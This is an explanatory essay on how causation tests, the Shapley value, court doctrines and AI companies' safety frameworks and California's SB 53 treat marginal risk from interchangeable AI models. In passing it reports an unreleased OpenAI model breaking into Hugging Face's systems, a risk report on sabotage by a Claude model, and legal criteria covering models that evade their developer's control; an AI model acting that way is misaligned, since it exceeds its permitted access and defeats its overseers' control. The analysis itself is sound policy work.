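Suppose three companies have each released a model good enough for a certain attack. An attacker who would fail without such a model uses model A and succeeds. Courts usually begin with the *but-for test*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test is whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's action. Without model A, the attacker would have used B or C, and withholding B or C would have changed nothing because the attacker used A.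 No company's release therefore counts as a cause under this test, although the attack would have failed if all three had held back.

A harm like this is *overdetermined*, which means it would still have happened if any one of its sufficient causes had been absent. The example assumes the attacker would switch models if A were unavailable. If he wouldn't, A's developer is a but-for cause of the harm and the puzzle doesn't arise.

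### The NESS test

Lawyers usually illustrate overdetermination with two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that under the but-for test neither fire is a cause of the damage, which contradicts common sense and court decisions.

The best-known alternative is the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Wright (1985) named in *Causation in Tort Law*. It counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the result but would not have been enough without it. The first fire, dry wood, oxygen and a standing house make up one such set, and the second fire belongs to another, so both fires are causes.

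The whole process also has to run its course. In an example from Wright and Puppe, a woman drinks a deadly poison, but someone kills her with an axe before it takes effect. The axe blow is a cause of her death and the poison isn't. In the AI example, models B and C are like the poison, because they could have led to the attack but didn't. The answer changes if the attacker used more than one model:

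| What the attacker did | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| Used only A, with B and C available | None | A |
| Used all three, when any one was enough | None | A, B and C |
| Used all three, when any two were enough | None | A, B and C |
| Used A and B for different steps, with no substitute for either | A and B | A and B |

A company can be a cause of harm without being responsible for it. The company that supplied the attacker's electricity also passes the NESS test, but it did nothing wrong. Wright and Puppe therefore treat responsibility as a separate question.

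Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, writes that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they know of it, though he is not a neutral judge. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects to the looser standards that American courts use in cases with several causes. Weigand worries that a court could blame a defendant whose conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The third row of the table shows such a case.

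### What the developers did together

Under the NESS test, the developers of B and C are not responsible, although they behaved just like A's developer and the attacker only happened to pick A. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to criticise all three. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither person made a difference. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

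This requires a rule about who belongs to the set. Parfit picks the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Taken literally, that group is the attacker alone, because the harm would not have happened if the attacker had chosen not to attack. The rule applies to developers only if the attacker's plans are taken as given. The group is then the developers of A, B and C, without a fourth company whose model was too weak for the attack. Under this rule, two companies share the blame even though the attacker never used their models, which many people will find hard to accept.

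Parfit didn't think people should make decisions by dividing the total benefit among those who produce it. In one of his examples, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform together. One of the four could instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would then take the empty place on the platform. If each rescuer gets credit for a quarter of the miners, joining the group counts as saving 25 people and looks better than saving ten. But if that rescuer goes elsewhere, 110 people are saved instead of 100.

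Parfit's miners example gives a laboratory reason to ask what its own release would change, and his shooting example gives it reason to ask whether the release would also make it part of a group that does harm. Parfit considered both questions relevant, and they can have different answers.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed a way to divide a total among the people who produced it in 1953. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and record how much each one adds on arrival. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

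$$\text{share of } i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{all orders}} \left[ v(\text{earlier arrivals and } i) - v(\text{earlier arrivals}) \right]$$

Here *n* is the number of models, and *v* is the risk that a group of models adds to a world without AI. Suppose three interchangeable models together add 0.18 expected successful attacks a year, as in the earlier example with 20 attackers. Whichever model arrives first adds 0.18, and the others add nothing. Each model arrives first in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley share is 0.18 × 2/6 = 0.06 attacks a year.

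In the actual order of release, the last model adds nothing, or almost nothing if it is slightly better than the others. The Shapley value removes this advantage of arriving late. The effect is larger when later models are more capable. Suppose three models raise an attempt's chance of success from 0.10% to the levels below, and all 20 attackers use the best one available:

| Model | Chance of success | Successes a year added on release | Shapley share |
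|---|---|---|---|
| First released | 0.55% | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Second released | 0.91% | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Third released | 1.00% | 0.018 | 0.084 |

All three models could have added the first 0.090, so each gets a third of it. Only the second and third could have added the next 0.072, so each of them gets half. Only the third could have added the last 0.018, so it gets all of that. The third model adds the least when it is released, but it has the largest share of the total because it would have added the most if it had been released first.

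The Shapley value still needs a baseline. If *v* measured risk relative to a world with existing open-weight models instead of a world without AI, every share could be tiny. The Shapley value also averages over orders of arrival that may have been impossible, such as one in which a model arrives before the model it learned from.

Each company's share also shrinks as more companies release interchangeable models. Ten such models would have shares of 0.018 each, below the earlier example's limit of 0.02, while the total stayed at 0.18. A limit on each company's Shapley share would therefore have the same problem as a limit on each release.

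### How courts have handled it

Courts regularly depart from the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they always impose liability on wrongdoers whose acts were each enough to cause the harm, and they also impose it when any two of three acts would have been enough. But they don't hold anyone liable for a cause that something else pre-empted, like the poison in the axe example. This rule would protect the developers of B and C from liability.

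Some courts have kept to the but-for test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the heroin, so the Supreme Court refused to apply the longer sentence that dealers face when their drugs cause a death.

Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the owners of asbestos mines. In their example, a worker has spent time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other mines. In some places, courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, each mine's exposure is a cause because, combined with exposure from one other mine, it is enough to produce the disease.

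In real asbestos cases, the problem has often been a lack of evidence. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the disease. Britain's House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased a worker's risk. This rule would help the victim of an AI-assisted attack if investigators knew that the attacker had used several models but not which one had enabled the attack.

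If investigators don't know which model an attacker used, the closest precedent is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies with a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills.

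New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). As Wright and Puppe explain, the court held a company liable even if it could prove that its pills couldn't have harmed a particular plaintiff, because exceptions would have upset the sharing of liability across the market.

*Market-share liability* can divide damages differently from the Shapley value. If three equally dangerous models have 60%, 25% and 15% of the market, and an attack does 10 million dollars of damage, their developers would pay 6 million, 2.5 million and 1.5 million. Under the Shapley value, each would pay about 3.3 million. Market shares are meant to approximate the likelihood that each company supplied the harmful product, while Shapley shares depend on what each product could have done.

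Market shares would be a poor guide to which AI model an attacker used. All DES pills had the same formula, but AI models differ in ability and safeguards, and a model popular with office workers may be unpopular with criminals. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns aren't interchangeable and their makers marketed them differently. An AI developer could easily make the same argument.

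### How far could liability reach AI developers?

No court appears to have decided a case in which several AI models could each have enabled the same harm. A federal judge allowed a wrongful-death lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports on a growing number of similar cases, including one against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that ChatGPT gave tactical help to mass shooters, according to X-Risk Daily's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT provided tactical assistance to mass shooters* (2026). These cases concern identified chatbots, so courts can decide them without dividing liability among interchangeable models.

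Developers of closed models often keep records of conversations, which could show which model an attacker used. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no such record. The doctrines for unidentified defendants are therefore more likely to matter for open-weight models.

Victims would face a more basic obstacle in misuse cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a later person's free and deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation, so the attacker may be liable but not the developer. Courts make exceptions when the defendant's conduct was negligent because of the risk of that very crime. A developer that had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable.

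A developer's liability could also depend on how a court describes what it did wrong. If the developer's fault was releasing a dangerous product, the rules for harmful acts apply. If its fault was failing to add safeguards, the court may treat that as an omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts mostly impose no liability when several people failed to act and each failure alone would have been enough for the harm, even if they all had a duty to act. The mine owners in Williams and colleagues' analogy are in a similar position, so the analogy may apply less widely than it first seems.

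The argument that the harm "would have happened anyway" has a legal version, which Wright and Puppe call the "no worse off" limitation. It applies when something for which no one is legally responsible would almost certainly have caused the same injury. A developer might use it if the attacker could have succeeded with a textbook, but it wouldn't help if the alternative was another company's negligently released model. Even the textbook defence could fail because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts almost always hold the wrongdoer liable when a wrongful act and a natural event such as an avalanche are each enough to cause a harm.

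Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be especially strong against a company that recognises a risk, adds safeguards, and later weakens them because of a competitor. The original safeguards would be evidence that the company had foreseen the danger.

All these rules apply after someone has been harmed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay, so the prospect of compensating victims can't fully deter companies from risking one. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, based on the risk the company took. A court that did this would need to choose a baseline for measuring that risk. For the third of three interchangeable models, the added risk is almost zero compared with the world on its release day, 0.06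 by the Shapley value, and 0.18 compared with a world without AI.

### An argument about three developers

In *marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 post on his blog *The Real AI*, machine-learning professor David Krueger argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk. He also considers this reasoning uncooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

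Krueger imagines a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. Its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. That doesn't make their own conduct acceptable, and a correct calculation of marginal risk wouldn't justify it either. If the two risks are independent, each laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points to the other's 1%. The example shows that other people's recklessness doesn't necessarily make one's own marginal risk small. It doesn't cover interchangeable models, where one more adds very little risk.

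The commenter's example of three developers, described earlier, showed that one developer's marginal risk can be far more than three to ten times lower than the total. Each has an independent 80% chance of building a lethal system and a 10% chance of having aligned it (made it reliably act as people intend). Only the first system counts, because an aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from following. With *n* developers,

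$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^n)$$

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last to join | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 43.2 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 29.76 points |

The third developer's marginal risk is 1/31 of the total, not a third. Krueger accepted that his calculation was too simple and added a footnote to the post. The calculation works better when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such a system, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total.

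The correction weakens Krueger's arithmetic, but it supports his larger complaint. A small marginal risk is no evidence that the situation is acceptable.

The calculation leaves out coordination, as the commenter acknowledges. If all three developers agreed to stop and did so, the chance would fall from 89.28% to zero. Krueger adds that with risks this high, the developers may be in a stag hunt, a game in which each would prefer to stop if it trusted the others to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by continuing whatever the others did. Trust can be hard to establish, especially between countries. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* discusses the worry that, if only American companies paused, Chinese models would pose the same danger.

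The developers' successes and failures may also be correlated, because they use similar technology. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all three build a dangerous system and a 20% chance that none does. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% whether there is one developer or three, so the second and third add no risk. Correlation can therefore make a developer's marginal risk even smaller without making the world any safer than it would be with one developer.

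Competition can increase the risk that another developer adds. Suppose two developers would each have a 20% chance of aligning their systems, but a third makes everyone hurry and cuts this to 10%. The chance of catastrophe rises from 76.8% to 89.28%, so the third developer adds about 12.5 percentage points instead of 2.88. Krueger mentions in a footnote that more developers might encourage more risk-taking, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

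### When the two questions have opposite answers

Another commenter objected that people justify work on advanced AI by saying they will improve the odds of a good future, not by saying their marginal risk is small. Krueger replied that he was criticising marginal risk as an institution, not particular people's reasons.

The same model shows how the commenter's argument could work. Suppose the third developer is more careful and has a 50% chance of aligning its system, while the other two still have 10%. Each is equally likely to be first. The chance of catastrophe is then about 76%, compared with 86.4% without the careful developer, so its presence lowers the risk by about 10 points. Its Shapley share is still positive, at about 8 points, because the Shapley value includes orders in which the careful developer comes first and its system creates a 40% risk where there was none.

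Both figures are correct. The 10-point reduction is the predicted effect of the careful developer joining two others who won't stop. The 8-point share is its part of a total that all three created. A company deciding whether to join needs the prediction, and a court or regulator dividing the costs could reasonably use the share. In this example all three should stop together, which neither figure shows.

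*EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about charity. Marginal reasoning finds the best next step for one more person, taking everyone else's behaviour as given, so it is a poor guide to what everybody should do.

Even after separating the questions, people who accept all the arithmetic can disagree about whether a company may treat its rivals' recklessness as outside its control when its own plans are part of the reason they keep going. They can also disagree about the developers of models B and C. Under the NESS test, these developers are not responsible because the attacker never used their models, while on a Parfit-style view all three companies are to blame for making the attack possible. The developer of an interchangeable fourth model could truthfully say that withholding it would prevent almost nothing. Krueger would still object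 to the release, since each of the other three developers could say the same.

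## What do companies' safety frameworks compare their models with?

Anthropic and OpenAI compare their models mainly with tools from a past year, while Microsoft and Amazon have used whatever is publicly available at the time. Some important thresholds have no stated baseline. Several companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards, or to hold off on stronger ones, if their rivals' safeguards are weak.

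By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with safety frameworks, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. The wording that sets the baseline is called a *comparator clause*:

| Company and version | What it compares the model with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | New kinds of weapon: for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. AI research: earlier rates of progress |
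| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry: the tools of 2021. AI research: 2024. Hacking: "existing" obstacles, with no date |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Biology and chemistry: the tools of 2021, or public information and search engines at the lowest level |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI research: historical rates of progress |
| Meta, 2025 | Other existing tools, with a test of whether a threat depends on this one model |
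| Microsoft, 2025 | Tools and information available at the time, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, 2025 | Other publicly available research or tools |
| xAI, 2025 | Nothing: its main misuse test is how often the model answers forbidden requests |

The last five rows describe 2025 versions. Companies revise these policies often, so newer versions may differ. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

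### OpenAI's 2021 and 2024 baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the 2021 comparison is close to a no-AI baseline.

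Anthropic's example year, 2023, is only two years after OpenAI's 2021, but by then people had GPT-4. Suppose novices succeed at a task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best AI models of 2023, and 6% with a new model. The new model triples their success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by only half compared with 2023. Neither company's policy gives a number for how much help is too much, but if both drew the line at a doubling, the model would cross OpenAI's line and stay below Anthropic's.

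For AI research, OpenAI's baseline is how its own researchers worked in 2024. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It can reach Critical by speeding up progress fivefold for several months. For example, an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 might take four weeks instead of the 20 it would have taken in 2024.

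OpenAI's framework rates a model High for hacking if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. The framework sets no date for "existing", so this baseline can change over time. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists and so its own model can't remove it.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework has three levels of biological and chemical risk. The middle level keeps the 2021 baseline. The lowest level includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", but the framework sets no date for this comparison.

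A model could fit OpenAI's descriptions of both levels. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so a model might be only slightly better than today's search and still help a novice far more than anything available in 2021. OpenAI would presumably choose the higher level, but the wording is unclear about which one applies.

### Anthropic's 2023 baseline

In its May 2025 policy, version 2.2, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to a model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice, but kept it because it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models was creating.

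The same policy used a different baseline to judge whether safeguards were working. Testers had to show that attackers were very unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Those tools improve every year, so the test gets easier to pass.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.10% chance of success with the resources of 2023, 0.45% with a public open-weight model, and 0.50% with a company's model whose refusals he has bypassed. Compared with the resources of 2023, the company's model makes him five times as likely to succeed, so it may well need strong safeguards. Compared with other available tools, it adds only 0.05 percentage points, so its safeguards could pass the test even though he bypassed them.

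Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Anthropic no longer names a baseline. It recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it doesn't specify the baseline for that comparison.

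A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. As an example of what "otherwise" means, a footnote describes a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Because that footnote holds the baseline at 2023, a public model that can replace the specialist crosses the threshold, and so does the next equally capable model. If "otherwise" meant the world as it is today, the second model wouldn't cross it, because teams could already use the first model instead of recruiting a specialist.

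### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

Anthropic has also changed its baseline for AI research. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, while more efficient methods were worth another factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the top threshold if it caused two years of such progress in one:

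$$35^2 = 1{,}225$$

Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000-fold.

Version 3.4 drops the fixed period. Progress now has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the increase.

The second comparison gives a different result if progress would otherwise have slowed down. Suppose progress without AI was once 9-fold a year but would by now have fallen to 3-fold, and AI keeps it at 9-fold. Without AI, a 9-fold gain would now take two years (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a present-day world without it, even though the rate is the same as in the past.

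Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed in this case. It wants to detect the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster and faster, and it argues that a steady rate of progress is a reason to expect the rate to stay steady. Its comparison is sensible for this purpose, but anyone who wanted to know how much of today's progress depends on AI would need the other comparison, which shows that AI accounts for half of it.

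### Meta's "uniquely enabling" test

In its 2025 framework, Meta put a model in the most serious category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat. Attackers had to be able to carry out the threat with this model and unable to do so without it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, A and B, and either is enough:

| Models available | Can attackers carry out the threat? |
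|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| Only A | Yes |
| Only B | Yes |
| A and B | Yes |

If two models could each enable a threat and both are available, neither uniquely enables it, because removing one leaves attackers with the other. The but-for test in law has the same gap when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm.

The result depends on the order of release. If A comes out first, its developer can't point to a substitute, so A meets the test and B later does not. Both can avoid meeting it if they come out together, or if each developer counts the other's expected release. Once B is public, A could also stop meeting the test if it were reassessed.

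Meta's next category down covered models that gave attackers significant help without enabling the whole threat, so a model that wasn't in the top category could still face limits on its release. But whether help counts as significant also depends on the baseline. If B is already available, A may give attackers no additional help.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it wrote its criteria for which risks to track, and one of those criteria closes this gap. It requires a risk to be "net new", meaning that people can't already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools "without access to frontier AI". This baseline leaves out both A and B, so neither can be used to excuse the other. However, OpenAI judges individual models by the thresholds described above, not by this criterion.

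### What the competitor clauses allow

A *competitor clause* lets a company change its safeguards because of what its rivals do. Anthropic's first one was very narrow:

| Policy | What would trigger the clause | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop | Consult government authorities, and make the case publicly as far as possible |
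| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

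The reasoning changed between the first row and the second. As Williams and Freund quote it, the 2023 exception applied "where AI itself is helpful in such defense", so Anthropic would have loosened its own restrictions to prevent a catastrophe. Under the later clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards even without such a benefit, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

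That wording implies that the increase is small because of the rival's conduct. OpenAI's condition is stricter because the company has to assess the increase before it acts, however hard that may be. Anthropic could also act when a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two companies with clauses like this could each cite the other's unfinished model to justify acting, which is the circular reasoning described earlier for open-weight releases.

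Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to the rules on amending the policy. Williams and Freund say that the clause made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, but that many people took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic failed to correct them.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 framework. It presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

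Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the competitor clause. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI tells the group to consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on rivals' models and public evidence of their safeguards. A rival's dangerous model could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary release decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but its promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's applies only if it formally lowers its requirements.

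AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

### How Anthropic reversed its clause in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, stopping well-resourced governments from stealing a model's parameters is now an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong promises that it could weaken if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

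The strongest of these conditional promises apply to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic reserves for models that cross its AI research threshold:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | At least match those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
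| A close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. But the change affects what happens when nobody knows how careful a rival is. Under the old policy, Anthropic's strong safeguards stayed in place if it couldn't show that a rival was careless. Now its promise to match its close rivals applies only if it can show that all of them are careful.

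The word "every" makes the second situation hard to reach. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has a 90% chance of showing that its protections are strong. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four succeed is only about 66%, and a single failure releases Anthropic from its promise.

The first two promises also don't cover a model that could help a novice make a known weapon but doesn't reach the AI research threshold. For that danger, Anthropic relies on its unconditional promise to maintain its existing protections.

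### Absolute and marginal risk in Risk Reports

In the same rewrite, Anthropic promised to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each one covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones. The first appeared in February 2026.

For each kind of threat, Anthropic has to describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In the first example with 20 attackers, if the figures already allowed for safeguards, a Risk Report would have to cover the full 0.2 expected successes a year, not only the 0.0002 that the model added compared with the best open-weight one.

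A marginal analysis is required only if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from models like its own to be high, and partly relies on rivals' risk to justify going ahead. It then has to explain

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how much that comparison influenced its decision
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing better ones
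- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it themselves.

These rules make it harder to present a small marginal risk as proof of safety, but they leave the key judgements to Anthropic, which decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether the marginal argument played a major role. The company must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund conclude that the system still relies largely on self-reporting.

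They also compare a Risk Report with the pause that Anthropic used to promise. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway. They worry about this less than some critics do, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

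### Why Anthropic wanted the change

Anthropic had a second reason for rewriting its policy, besides the fear of falling behind careless rivals. Williams and Freund attribute this reason partly to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models hadn't crossed one, which could have misled the public about the risk.

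It was also becoming harder to judge whether models had reached the thresholds. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of them, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like, and still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatic acceleration.

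If the problem is that no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, be campaigning hard for regulation. Williams and Freund think it has done less than that reasoning requires, although they recognise that the political climate makes progress difficult. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither promise would reduce its lead much.

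### Has any company used a competitor clause?

No company appears to have announced that it has used such a clause. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it pauses while careless developers carry on, had not arisen. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have used its old clause, but it chose to rewrite the policy instead.

The lack of an announcement is better evidence in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI has promised to make one. But it can't show whether rivals' models have influenced the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary decisions about safeguards.

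In the summer of 2026, OpenAI publicly moved towards stricter safeguards. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company paused some of its work and tightened its controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Rivals without similar monitoring avoid this overhead, and such competitive pressure could tempt a company to use its clause.

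In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Much of it dated from 2023, and the company's models were reaching thresholds that had once been distant, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the Astra model Critical for hacking under the existing framework. The rewritten version doesn't appear to be public yet.

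Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the August changes as better monitoring, more work on alignment, and tighter limits on what models can access. None of these involves a baseline, so they don't indicate whether OpenAI will keep the 2021 comparison or its competitor clause.

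## What do laws and official codes compare AI models with?

Under California's law on advanced AI, dangerous information from a model doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if people can also get it from a source other than an AI model. The exception doesn't cover information they can get only from a rival's model. The European Union's code of practice doesn't name a baseline for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, but it doesn't require developers to protect a model against theft if a better one is free to download.

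### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

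The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
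- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The comparator clause is an exception to this definition. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is also publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. This definition of a foundation model has no minimum size, so it includes even a small open-weight model from 2023.

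The baseline therefore includes textbooks, scientific papers and ordinary websites, but not other companies' chatbots. It probably includes specialised AI tools, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, because they aren't designed for general use. This is close to a no-AI baseline, but it grows as people publish more because the clause doesn't set a date.

The exception applies only to information, so it matters mainly for weapons. It doesn't cover a model that attacks a company's network on its own, even if someone could have done much the same with Metasploit. The law's cyber category also leaves out attacks with meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign described earlier, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar attack might fall outside the category.

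"Expert-level" adds a second comparison, with human specialists, which could exclude models that fall short of a specialist but would still help a beginner.

### What is a "substantially similar form"?

The law doesn't define this phrase. Suppose the facts needed for a dangerous procedure are scattered across 40 public scientific papers, and a model combines them into a single set of instructions that isn't public. The exception applies if the phrase refers only to the facts, but the risk counts if the phrase also refers to the way they are put together.

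Troubleshooting is even harder to classify. Suppose a beginner uploads a photo of a failed experiment and the model explains what went wrong. No website contains that exact answer, but a textbook may contain the general principle. A broad reading of the exception would exclude much of the help that distinguishes a model from a search engine.

The exception also differs from calculating marginal risk by subtraction, which requires a company to estimate how likely attackers are to succeed without the model. Under SB 53, the company only has to establish whether the information is public, not whether attackers would have found it. If a dangerous method is on one obscure web page, the exception could apply even though the model explains the method to anyone who asks.

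### When AI output ends up on a website

The baseline excludes AI models, but people post the models' answers online:

| What someone finds on the web | Does it come from a source other than a foundation model? |
|---|---|
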